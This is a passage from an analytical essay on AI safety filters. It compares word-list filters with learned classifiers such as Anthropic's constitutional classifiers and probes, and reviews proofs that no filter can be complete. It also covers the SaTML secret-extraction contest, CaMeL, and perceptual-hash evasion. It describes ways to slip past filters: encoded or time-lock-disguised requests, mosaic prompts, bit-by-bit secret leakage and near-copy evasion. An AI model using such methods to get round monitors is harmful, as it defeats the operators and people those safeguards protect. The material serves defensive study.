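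The results on scale are better evidence. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones generally caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate. For input classifiers, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks also narrowed as size increased. More training data and more kinds of augmentation helped too. Pattern filters don't improve in this way, because adding an entry doesn't help them catch strings that aren't on the list.

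### What the successor changed

According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first version of these classifiers made the models more expensive to use and frustrated people who asked harmless questions. It also had a security weakness because its two classifiers each checked half of the conversation. Red-teamers found harmful exchanges in which neither half looked harmful by itself.

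Cunningham and colleagues first fixed the weakness by replacing the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request that produced it. This needed no new kind of training, because the existing input classifier worked well on whole exchanges. Red-teamers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt. But a fairly large model now had to check every answer as well as every request, which increased the computation required by half.

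A smaller classifier, about a third of the size, was added in front to reduce compute. It checked every exchange and passed the suspicious ones, roughly one in ten, to the larger classifier. Many false alarms were acceptable because an alarm led only to a closer check. This system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, though part of the saving came from newer models and better engineering. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it ran on all the traffic.

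In the final version a probe does that work. It uses activations from every layer of the guarded model and averages its raw scores over a short window, so that one odd token doesn't set off an alarm. Training it raises the same difficulty as the output classifier, because the label describes the whole exchange. Many harmful exchanges open harmlessly, and ordinary training would punish the probe for giving those openings a low score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token by

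$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_k e^{\bar z_k}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the average raw score over the latest 16 tokens. A harmless opening with a low score gets almost no weight, so the probe can score it correctly without a penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a lot of weight and a heavy penalty.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the service decides those cases using a nearly equal mix of the probe's and the larger classifier's scores. The table shows how much compute each version uses and the share of real requests it refused.

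| System | Computing cost, relative to the first generation | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| First generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the first generation still added about 24%. Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%, if the baseline is Cunningham and colleagues' own measurement of a first-generation system in its first week on real traffic. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the fall look larger. The probe saved money but made the final system refuse slightly more than the two versions before it. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives 0.036% because it presents the two-stage system. Some of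 the refusals in every row will have been correct.

### How other learned filters do on known attacks

Anthropic tested its own product, and on a few subjects. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran a broader static test. They collected 417 harmful requests in ten categories and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. They then applied ten published jailbreaks to seven language models and checked the results with six learned filters. An attack passed only if the filter flagged neither the request nor the answer. (GradSafe, which uses the internal gradients of a language model, checked requests only.)

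They conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack. That is a low bar, as their results on plain requests without any jailbreak show:

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless counterparts flagged | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.46 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
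| o3 as judge | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |

Prompt Guard stopped almost every attack, but it also flagged every harmless request, so its results can't show whether it generalises. The reasoning model o3 supports the argument better. It let through at most 9% of any attack, and usually far less, though it flagged one in seven of the harmless counterparts. Llama Guard had the best balance of errors, and it let through between 0% and 48%, depending on the attack and the model.

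Xin and colleagues find that attacks that leave the harmful meaning visible are easy to catch, even if they work very well on a model with no filter. Without a filter, one such attack succeeded at least 97% of the time on four of the seven models. OpenAI's filter, Llama Guard and o3 each stopped nearly all of it on those four, as supporters of learned classifiers would predict. But another attack that Xin and colleagues put in the same group still got past OpenAI's filter at least 28% of the time.

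Attacks that conceal their meaning lasted longer. One attack that encodes the request got past OpenAI's filter between 41% and 81% of the time, but got past o3, used as a filter, at most 2% of the time. This large difference is consistent with the condition that a filter must be able to decode whatever the model can. The rates include attempts that the model itself refused, so not every pass was a successful attack.

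The mistakes on harmless requests count against the view. The filters flagged a request for a poem about the Holocaust and one for a history of bomb technology. Xin and colleagues observe that the filters still react to words such as "bomb", much as a word list would. A classifier trained to detect meaning may partly detect vocabulary instead.

### The comparison that left out pattern filters

Wang and colleagues tested 13 set-ups of guardrails (their word for filters) against nine attacks on Llama 3, a model that anyone can download. They claim that learned filters generalise better than rule-based ones, but they discuss keyword lists and regular expressions without testing them. The only guardrail they tested and class as rule-based is SmoothLLM, which looks for stock phrases in the replies to its altered copies of a request. It did worst of all, with attacks succeeding 30% of the time,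 compared with 24% with no guardrail. This result is very little evidence of how well a list of forbidden strings would work.

The learned guardrails varied widely. The best of them, GuardReasoner, writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. It reduced the average attack success rate from 24% to 13.5%. The average stayed that high mainly because of one attack, which spreads the request over a whole conversation, adapts as it goes, and succeeded about 91% of the time with or without GuardReasoner. On the other eight attacks, the average fell from 15% to under 4%.

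Language was another weak point. Wang and colleagues tried 315 harmful requests in Bengali. Prompt Guard let all of them through, Llama Guard let through 95% when it checked only the request, and GuardReasoner let through 35%. So at least two classifiers failed at what the French customer was supposed to illustrate. Llama 3 gave harmful answers to only 4% of the requests even without a guardrail, so few of them did any harm. A model that was more fluent in Bengali or refused less often would have depended much more on its filter.

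Filters that checked the answer along with the request did better on both kinds of error. WildGuard, for example, wrongly flagged more than 10% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench when it checked the request alone, and under 5% when it also checked the answer. It also let through far fewer attacks when it checked both. Checking the answer adds the usual delay of an output filter, unless the classifier can score the answer token by token, as Anthropic's does.

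### A guard built like the model it guards

One objection to protecting one neural network with another is that both learn from similar text by similar methods, so an attack that fools the model might also fool the classifier.

Supporters reply that the guard has a much narrower task than the model, because it only has to produce a score. The model must follow instructions on any subject and also refuse when it should, and a jailbreak exploits the tension between the two. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers worked best when they started from a model with no safety training. Ordinary safety training had trained the model on a broad definition of harm, which might cover every mention of explosives, and this interfered with the precise rules in the constitution.

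Developers can also retrain a guard without changing the model. Sharma and colleagues first tried to train the model itself to resist attacks that had worked, but the resistance didn't transfer reliably, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. They later replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts against different set-ups. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model without safety training and 14% for one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The rates without classifiers were low because many red-teamers had changed the meaning of the question to get past the classifiers.

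Wang and colleagues ran 203 prompt injections from a public collection past guardrails built on language models. None of the guardrails abandoned its task to follow the injected instructions, though many failed to flag them as attacks. This is mildly reassuring at best, because nobody had written those injections to target guardrails.

The sceptic has more trouble explaining the probe in Anthropic's final system, which runs on the guarded model's own activations and so is as closely related to that model as a guard can be. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, none of them from people whose attempts had gone into the training data. It did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless science questions. The mistakes of the probe and the separate classifier also overlapped less than those of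 two separate classifiers, which is why combining the probe's score with the classifier's worked better than using either alone.

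## The view that no filter of either kind can be a security boundary

Some computer scientists, many of them cryptographers, think better engineering won't close all the gaps in either kind of filter. They accept that a filter can make attacks harder, but not that it can be a security boundary, meaning a barrier that holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. Their case rests mainly on two sets of mathematical results. Both are correct, but they rule out less than these researchers sometimes suggest.

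### Why no program can judge every program

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) separates rules about form, such as "no answer may contain these strings", from rules about meaning, such as "no answer may explain how to commit tax fraud". A filter can enforce rules about form perfectly, but the paper gives three arguments that no filter can perfectly enforce rules about meaning.

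The first argument concerns computer code, which language models write in large amounts. Suppose the confectioner wants to block any program that deletes the customer database. An attacker submits a program that runs a long calculation and then deletes the database. The program does harm only if the calculation finishes, so a perfect filter would have to determine, for any calculation, whether it ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and computer scientists have known since the 1930s that it is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve it for every case. Glukhov and colleagues use a more general result, Rice's theorem of 1953, which covers every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

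Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every possible text, a filter that makes no mistakes exists if and only if the rule it enforces is decidable. A list of banned phrases is decidable, because a filter can check for them in one pass through the text. For an undecidable rule, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and a filter that never lets a forbidden text through must block infinitely many harmless ones.

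This matters less in practice than it seems. Real answers have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and in principle a perfect filter could be an enormous table with a verdict for each, though the theorem gives no way to build it. A filter that makes infinitely many mistakes can also make them very rarely. Amer and colleagues point out that a filter could pass the harmless texts from a large enough set of common answers and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden text, and the share of ordinary answers it blocked could be made as small as desired, but somebody would first have to sort the set correctly. Glukhov and colleagues concede in *Position* (2024), the revised version of their paper, that attackers may not be able to find the undecidable cases.

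### Coded answers

The second argument works even for short answers. If a text is forbidden, a coded version of it should be too, at least when the recipient can decode it.

Suppose the confectioner's filter permits "We open at nine" and forbids "Project Marzipan is an almond sweet". Now imagine a code that swaps these two sentences. For a customer who has the code, "We open at nine" gives away the secret. A filter that checks only the answer can't tell whether the customer has such a code, and the same goes for any other pair of sentences. Let $\Sigma^n$ be the set of all answers up to the maximum length $n$, and $P$ the set that the filter may safely permit. Then there are only two possibilities:

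$$P = \emptyset \quad \text{or} \quad P = \Sigma^n$$

So the filter has to block everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the model can apply any code a user describes, and that the user might have any code at all. The second assumption is very generous to the attacker, because a customer who could write down the swap in my example would already know the secret. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this and say a real attacker would need a general-purpose code, such as encryption, that works on answers the attacker has never seen. But encrypted text normally looks like gibberish, and a filter can refuse gibberish. I therefore read the theorem as showing how little we can infer from an answer alone. It doesn't establish that attackers can get any answer they want.

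### Harm assembled from permitted pieces

In the third argument, the attacker uses no code, but divides a forbidden request into harmless ones, asks them separately, and combines the answers. Glukhov and colleagues call these mosaic prompts. One customer might ask the confectioner's assistant which month the next sweet comes out, another which nuts the factory buys, and a third whether the new wrapper mentions allergies. Each answer is harmless alone, but together they reveal the project. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, whose component functions all have legitimate uses. They add that Isaac Asimov described the same loophole in fiction, where several robots together poison a human by each doing something apparently harmless.

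A filter that checks one exchange at a time cannot block an attack spread over several questions, however good the filter is, and a human reviewer who saw only one exchange at a time would do no better. Tracking whole conversations helps, but an attacker can spread the questions over several accounts or models from different companies.

In the extreme case, a filter permits only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". Glukhov and colleagues show that an attacker who can make the model choose between them based on a secret can extract the secret one bit at a time. The 20-character payment key carries about 119 bits, so 120 answers would be enough. The pattern filter's guarantee about the key would still hold, because no answer would contain the key.

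Outside this extreme case, the attacker needs to know how to divide the task and reassemble the results. Somebody who can do that for a dangerous project may already have much of the expertise the filter was supposed to withhold. Glukhov and colleagues accept this and think operators have to assess the risk case by case. They also note that researchers have already produced phishing websites in roughly this way, so the argument isn't purely theoretical.

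### Filters that run faster than the model

Filters usually take much less compute to run than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can leave a gap in the protection that no amount of training will close.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, even for somebody with many computers. In the standard version, from 1996, the maker multiplies two secret prime numbers $p$ and $q$ to get $n$, and picks a starting number $r$. The solver has to square $r$ a total of $t$ times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by $n$:

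$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

Take $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, so that $n = 77$. Starting from 2, the solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker has a shortcut. Since $2^{10} = 1024$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by $(p-1)(q-1) = 60$, the solution is simply $2^4 = 16$. With very large primes and a billion squarings, the maker still finishes almost at once, while the solver has to do the squarings one after another. Nobody has proved that solvers lack a shortcut, but cryptographers have looked for one for decades. (A quantum computer could break this version, and there are other candidates that might survive one.)

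The proof then has four steps:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a forbidden request. After some further processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits to anyone who hasn't had time to solve the puzzle.
2. A language model makes a random choice at each token when it writes. The attacker takes a model that writes ordinary, innocent prompts, and feeds it these digits in place of its usual random numbers. The result reads like any other customer's question.
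3. The model behind the filter works backwards from the question to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the forbidden request and answers it.
4. The filter has to decide before anyone could solve the puzzle. If it could distinguish these questions from ordinary ones, it could also distinguish the puzzle from random digits, which contradicts the assumption.

The filter therefore blocks disguised requests about as often as it blocks ordinary ones. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it stops about 0.1% of these attacks.

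Step 3 is the weak point. Ball and colleagues prove that a model can behave this way by constructing one that does. In 2025 they called its behaviour contrived. In the revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they reply that a regulator who can't inspect a model's internals needs a filter that works for every possible model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a good answer for the regulator, but the confectioner needs a filter for only one model, and the proof doesn't show that this model can recover random digits from a question about opening hours. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the result.

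Ball and colleagues also claim more than they prove when they write that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. If the model takes $t$ steps, the theorem rules out filters that take far fewer than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were one half and the model took a million steps, the theorem would rule out filters that take far fewer than a thousand steps, but would leave open whether one that takes half a million could work.

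Still, the general idea has some practical support. Quanta Magazine reports that a team led by Jaiden Fairoze, inspired by the theorem, used a much simpler disguise to get forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Ball and colleagues found that similar disguises raised the share of known jailbreaks that passed one small detector, Llama Guard, from 34% to between 66% and 88%.

### What the arguments assume

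The four arguments need different things from the attacker, the model and the filter.

| Argument | What the attacker needs | What the model must be able to do | Which filters it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidable programs | A program that the filter misjudges | Write programs of any length | Any filter meant to judge what code will do |
| Coded answers | A code that the filter lacks | Apply any code the user describes | Any filter for meaning that checks the answer alone |
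| Permitted pieces | A way to divide the task and reassemble it | Answer the separate questions | Any filter that checks each exchange alone |
| Time-lock puzzles | A puzzle and a source of ordinary prompts | Recover the puzzle from ordinary text and solve it | Any filter much faster than the model and without access to its internals |

All four apply directly to learned classifiers that check only text, since such classifiers are supposed to detect harmful meaning. None of them breaks a pattern filter's guarantee for its listed strings, but they do apply when the operator uses strings as a proxy for something else, as OpenAI did with the names that ChatGPT wouldn't write. For instance, a word list would also miss a request hidden in a time-lock puzzle, because it runs much faster than any language model.

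These are worst-case results, which means that they establish whether a bypass can exist and leave open how much work it takes to find one. Amer and colleagues give a simple bound that shows what is missing. Let $\alpha$ be the share of requests that come from attackers, $\sigma$ the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and $\lambda$ the least damage that such an answer does. Then

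$$\text{expected loss per request} \ge \alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

An operator can learn from an impossibility theorem not to count on $\sigma$ being zero. But the operator also needs to know whether $\sigma$ is one in ten or one in ten million, and somebody has to attack the filter and measure the result to find that out.

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, draws a similar practical lesson from a different proof. In 2026 he used Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical proof to argue that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't show attackers how to find the prompts that succeed, and Vassilev thinks defenders can still make new bypasses so hard to find that most attackers lack the resources. Ball and colleagues worry more about theoretical weaknesses. They cite a software flaw that experts had once regarded as a contrived edge case, which was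 later used in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

### Unreadable text, whole exchanges and stronger filters

Defenders can reply that a filter should block any text it can't read, much as Anthropic's input classifier already blocks attempts to agree on a private code. This meets much of the argument from coded answers, because practical encryption produces text that looks encrypted, but not the time-lock argument, in which the prompt reads like an ordinary question.

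A filter could instead reword every prompt, which might destroy anything hidden in the wording. Ball and colleagues prove that a hidden request can survive rewording if a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in generated text) can survive the same rewording. However, their proof requires the attacker and the model to share a secret, and no known watermark survives every kind of edit. Thorough rewording therefore looks to me like a reasonable defence, though it may also change what honest users meant.

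A filter can also check the answer together with the request, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their theorem about coded answers doesn't cover such a filter, because it receives the user's instructions for the code. An attacker could respond with standard cryptography, which lets two parties agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper reads every message. The filter then couldn't decode the answer, but it could still detect the request for encryption and refuse.

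Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters. They construct a model that hides harmful messages in ordinary-looking answers, using puzzles that take far longer to solve than any practical filter can run. The result holds even for filters that run longer than the model, but it assumes that the harm is very hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering a company away from certain kinds of customer. They accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem is no reason to expect a filter to miss a leaked key.

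Ball and colleagues object to using a filter as capable as the model itself because somebody would have to make sure the filter was trustworthy, and if it was, the company might as well use it to answer the questions. I don't find this convincing, because a filter's task is much narrower than the model's. The expense is a more serious objection. In a variant of the theorem, the attacker and the model share a secret key, and even a filter far more powerful than the model fails. An attacker might plant the key in the model's training data, which is much harder than typing a clever prompt.

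Probes can strengthen a filter with less computation, and the theorem doesn't cover them because they use the model's activations. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that external filters ignore a rich source of evidence inside the model. In the time-lock construction, the model has to decrypt the forbidden request before it can answer, so a probe would at least have something to detect. Glukhov and colleagues doubt that probes can provide guarantees, because activations are only a proxy for what a text means. Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested filters with several levels of access, including full access to the model. More computation reduced the rate of harmful answers, but the rate levelled off above zero.

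### Limiting what a deceived system can do

Like Microsoft, holders of this view recommend that operators expect some attacks to succeed and restrict what a deceived system can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a strict version of this principle, which is that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

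Restricting actions can provide the certainty that filters for meaning lack. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks each action just before it happens can always stop a program from deleting the customer database, provided that the monitor observes every action and can stop any of them. No filter can tell from the text of every program whether it will delete the database. Glukhov and colleagues propose giving every user, document and tool a level of trust, so that a tool obeys only instructions from a source at its own level or higher. They also suggest having the model choose its answers from a list of approved templates with blanks to fill in. Such an allowlist makes the assistant much less useful, and the choice of template can still leak information. An attacker who controlled the choice among 16 templates could extract the payment key in 30 answers.

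This advice suits prompt injection better than jailbreaks. A hijacked assistant usually does its damage through an action, such as sending an email, which the operator can forbid. A jailbreaker who wants dangerous instructions gets them by reading the answer, so the operator has no later action within the system to stop.

The best-known example of the approach is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program. The other reads the untrusted emails and web pages and extracts values from them, such as an address, but it can't use tools. As the plan runs, the software tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks those tags against fixed rules before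 each use of a tool. An instruction hidden in an email can therefore corrupt a value, but it can't add a step to the plan. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in a standard benchmark called AgentDojo and completed about as many tasks as before. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves, for an idealised version of such systems, that changes to untrusted data can't influence any value that the system treats as trusted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that the actual software doesn't fully achieve this, because its tags can miss cases where untrusted data decides which branch of the plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the design also can't handle tasks in which the untrusted material specifies the steps, so a user couldn't ask the assistant to carry out whatever a colleague's email requests.

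## How hard it is to get around a fixed filter

The impossibility proofs do not establish how much work a bypass takes. The fullest measurement for pattern filters comes from a contest at the 2024 SaTML conference, in which teams tried to stop a language model from revealing a secret of six random letters and digits. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues report in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) that attackers broke every defence at least once.

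### A contest over six characters

The organisers put the secret in the model's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Each defending team could add its own instructions and one or both of two output filters. The added instructions and each filter were limited to 512 characters. One filter was a small Python program that had access to the secret and could search each answer for it. The other was a language model given a written instruction, and it could rewrite the answer or refuse. The organisers rejected defences that made the model noticeably worse at ordinary questions, which left 44 of the 72 submitted. The guarded models were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both now long out of date.

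Attackers first had unlimited practice against every defence, with random secrets in place of the real one. They then tried to guess the real secret, with ten guesses per defence and a penalty for each chat. Over the whole contest they held 137,063 chats, of which 5,461 (4%) ended in a correct guess.

The 4% figure makes the defences look stronger than they were, because an attacker whose chat fails can start another. Of the 1,186 pairings of an attacking team with a defence, 610 (51%) ended with the team having extracted a secret at least once. Pairings averaged about 116 chats, including any after the first success. Breaking a defence still took some skill, since 30 of the 65 attacking teams never extracted a secret.

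### What the winning teams used each filter for

All three winning defences put decoys (fake secrets) in the system prompt. They gave most of the filtering to the Python program:

| Team | Python filter | Language-model filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hestia | Removed the secret and the decoys, even with changed capitals or a missing character, and put the rest of the answer in capitals | Restored normal capitals |
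| RSLLM | Removed the secret and common variants of it, and scrambled the capitals or made everything lower case | Repaired scrambled capitals and refused some suspicious answers |
| WreckTheLine | Removed the secret, including several encoded forms | None |

The attention to capitals makes sense because a secret of this kind contains five letters on average, and each can be a capital or not. An attacker who learns the secret but not which letters are capitals has about 32 versions to choose from and only ten guesses. The rule also applies to every answer, whether or not the filter recognises the secret in it. But the best attackers also found ways to recover the capitals.

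The RSLLM team expected adaptive attacks to get past its language-model filter, so it did not rely on the filter. Hestia complained instead that the language model made unwanted edits when its instructions covered more than capitals. These reports are weak evidence against learned classifiers in general, because the filters were general-purpose models with a short instruction and no special training, and far better models exist today. WreckTheLine, which also won a prize for its attacks, criticized pattern filters too, concluding that attackers can easily bypass a search for a listed string.

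### Why this was close to the best case

An operator rarely knows as much as these defenders did. They had the exact string, and because it was random, a filter could remove it with almost no risk of damaging a harmless answer. The filter did block that string, but attackers still got the secret out by having the model express it in forms the filter didn't cover. Debenedetti and colleagues expect filters to do worse when the operator wants to block a topic or another client's data, which nobody can write down as a short list.

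Upgrading the model behind a pattern filter may make the filter less effective. Hestia's team noticed that six of the seven best defences used Llama 2, although GPT-3.5 followed the defenders' instructions more faithfully. GPT-3.5 was harder to persuade, but once persuaded it could carry out complicated encodings. Llama 2 usually gave the secret with slight changes, which a filter could catch. This difference may explain why the Llama 2 defences did better.

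In some respects, though, the contest favoured the attackers. They could practise without limit, and the defenders couldn't change a filter once the attacks had begun. A six-character password also survives any encoding intact, whereas the disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested made Claude's answers to hard science questions much worse. The contest is therefore weaker evidence about long harmful answers than about passwords. But a successful attacker usually had to get past a system prompt and decoys as well as the filters. The contest never tested a pattern filter alone, which would presumably have been broken sooner.

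### Filters that give away their own rules

The most successful attackers worked out exactly how the defences operated and designed their attacks to suit. Some defences helped them by responding differently when an answer contained the real secret. An attacker who had extracted a string could use that difference to check whether it was the secret or a decoy, without using up a guess. Some filters replaced individual characters of the secret wherever they appeared, so even harmless answers came out altered and revealed some of those characters.

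The confectioner's filter has the same weakness. Suppose a rival has heard that the new sweet is called either Project Marzipan or Project Nougat. If the rival mentions each name to the assistant, the filter blocks only the real one, which reveals it. ChatGPT's users discovered its blocked names in much the same way.

The risk that a filter will confirm an attacker's guess at a secret depends on how many candidates the attacker has to try. A random 20-character key has far too many, so a filter that reacts only to the whole key reveals nothing useful. Fragments are much easier to guess, so an operator who widens the filter to catch them too may make the key easier to confirm. Names, code words and topics are the worst case, because an outsider can often make a short list of likely ones.

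### Near-copies that pass a perfect filter

GitHub's coding assistant Copilot learned from public code and sometimes reproduces it, so GitHub offers a pattern filter. In 2022, the filter blocked suggestions that shared about 150 characters with public code. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues tested this filter and built a stricter one, MemFree, to find out what a filter would miss even if it blocked every exact copy.

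MemFree checks each token before the model adds it to the answer. If the token would complete a listed run of ten tokens from the training data, the model has to choose another, so no listed run can appear in the answer, whatever the user types. The list is stored as a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses an entry but occasionally matches a run that isn't listed. For 800 gigabytes of training data, the filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, partly because it left out text that appears only once, which models are less likely to memorise.

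The models still copied memorised text. A model that had to change one token in ten could make a trivial change, such as a spelling mistake, an extra space or "&" for "and", and then return to the original text. It picked the next most likely token, which often led back to the memorised text, even though nobody had asked it to evade the filter.

Ippolito and colleagues measured the copying with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short runs of words two texts share, and counted anything above 0.75 as copied. In tests without a filter, they found up to twice as much copying this way as by searching for exact matches, so a filter for exact copies could miss up to half of the copying. They warn that the 0.75 threshold is rough and that a human judge might disagree in some cases.

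MemFree reduced copying. Without it, larger models produced text closer to the original, but with it the average similarity score stayed near 0.6 at every model size tested. Some answers were still close copies, and many of these were lists of numbers. In 0.16% of cases, the filter made the answer noticeably more similar to the original.

Copilot's commercial filter failed in similar ways. If a programmer's existing code followed a different style, Copilot could reproduce a well-known function in that style, and the filter didn't catch it. When given ordinary text from public sources, Copilot also got past the filter by changing capitals or spacing or making small errors. These tests are four years old, but Ippolito and colleagues expected the problem to grow, because a more capable model can restyle a text in more ways than anyone can list.

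Whether a near-copy does harm depends on what the operator wants to protect. For a copyright holder, a page with a few altered words is still a copy. A password with one wrong character may be useless to a thief, so blocking exact copies gives more protection in that case. But a password or phone number is usually shorter than ten tokens, so MemFree might let it through unaltered. Shorter entries would catch it but would also block many common phrases.

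### Altered images and false matches

Services that search for known illegal images use perceptual hashes, because an ordinary hash changes completely when a single pixel changes. A perceptual hash stays similar when somebody resizes or compresses the image, and the service flags an upload if its hash is within a set distance of a listed one. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ are widely used examples. This kind of pattern filter does have a setting, the distance, that trades misses against false alarms. It also gives some attackers the middle level of access that word lists don't allow, because anyone who can compute the hashes can measure whether a change to an image brought it closer to passing.

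Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, measured how often an attacker could alter a listed image so that it no longer matched but still showed the same thing. They assumed the scanning software runs on the user's own phone, as Apple proposed that year, so the attacker can compute as many hashes as needed. They made 10,000 attempts against each of five hash algorithms, including PDQ, and only one attempt failed.

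In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion, that PDQ, Apple's NeuralHash and PhotoDNA are all robust, after limiting the attacker to about 5,000 queries per image. Under that limit, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time against PDQ, 28% against NeuralHash and 92% against PhotoDNA. The PhotoDNA result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

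The two results for PDQ are compatible. Both studies required the hash to change by a similar amount, roughly 30% of its bits. But the attack by Jain and colleagues computed 800 hashes at each step and needed a few hundred steps for most images, or hundreds of thousands of hashes per image. Needing that many is a serious obstacle on a live service that limits or logs uploads, but not on the attacker's own phone.

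Microsoft has never published how PhotoDNA works, but that secrecy no longer offers much protection. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gives a mathematical description of a function that produced the same hashes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. Attacks based on this description succeed 100% of the time or close to it, and take seconds or minutes on a laptop. An attacker can also force two different images to match, which could incriminate an innocent person. Madden and colleagues had failed in every attempt to force such a match. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the new attacks affect the version now in use.

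An operator could respond by flagging images whose hashes are further from those on the list. Jain and colleagues tried three distances for each algorithm, and their attack still worked at the greatest, while false matches multiplied. For a list of 100,000 images and the 4.5 billion images that WhatsApp users shared each day in 2017, they estimated that PDQ would wrongly flag about 1 million images a day at the shortest distance and 1.6 billion at the greatest. Adding altered copies to the list wouldn't help much. When they altered the same image 50 times, the copies' hashes were typically about as far apart as the flagging distance, so listing one copy could easily fail to catch another.

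Perceptual hashes also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) ran PhotoDNA on 202,599 unaltered photos of celebrities' faces, including at least 4,629 near-duplicates. At a strict setting, PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of the near-duplicates and wrongly matched one pair of different photos. At a looser setting, it missed 17.8% and wrongly matched 32 pairs. Some of the near-duplicates are separate photos in almost the same pose, so the miss rate for true copies is probably lower.

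The European Commission has cited an estimate that PhotoDNA gives a false match at most once in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that the true rate is many orders of magnitude higher, but they count errors per image. Their photos form about 20.5 billion pairs, so the single false match at the strict setting is a rate of roughly 1 in 20 billion comparisons. A true rate of 1 in 50 billion could easily produce that by chance. At the looser setting, the rate is about 1 in 640 million comparisons. Even if the estimate is correct per comparison, it is misleading, because a service compares each upload with its whole list. If the list has a million entries, a rate of 1 in 20 billion comparisons would mean about one false alarm for every 20,000 face photos.

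Defences have improved since. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight neural-network perceptual hashes. Attackers with full knowledge of the hash succeeded 98.6% of the time, and those without access to its internals succeeded 20.6% of the time. The team's defence cut these rates to 11.8% and 1.3%. It compares two images many times, adding a little random noise each time, and goes by the most common result. It also invisibly alters each image before publication so that later copies are harder to disguise. A platform can do this for its users' photos, but not for illegal images already in circulation. These rates come from the team's own tests, and Nasr and colleagues have broken other defences whose developers also reported very low rates.

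### What the first bypass costs and how much it opens

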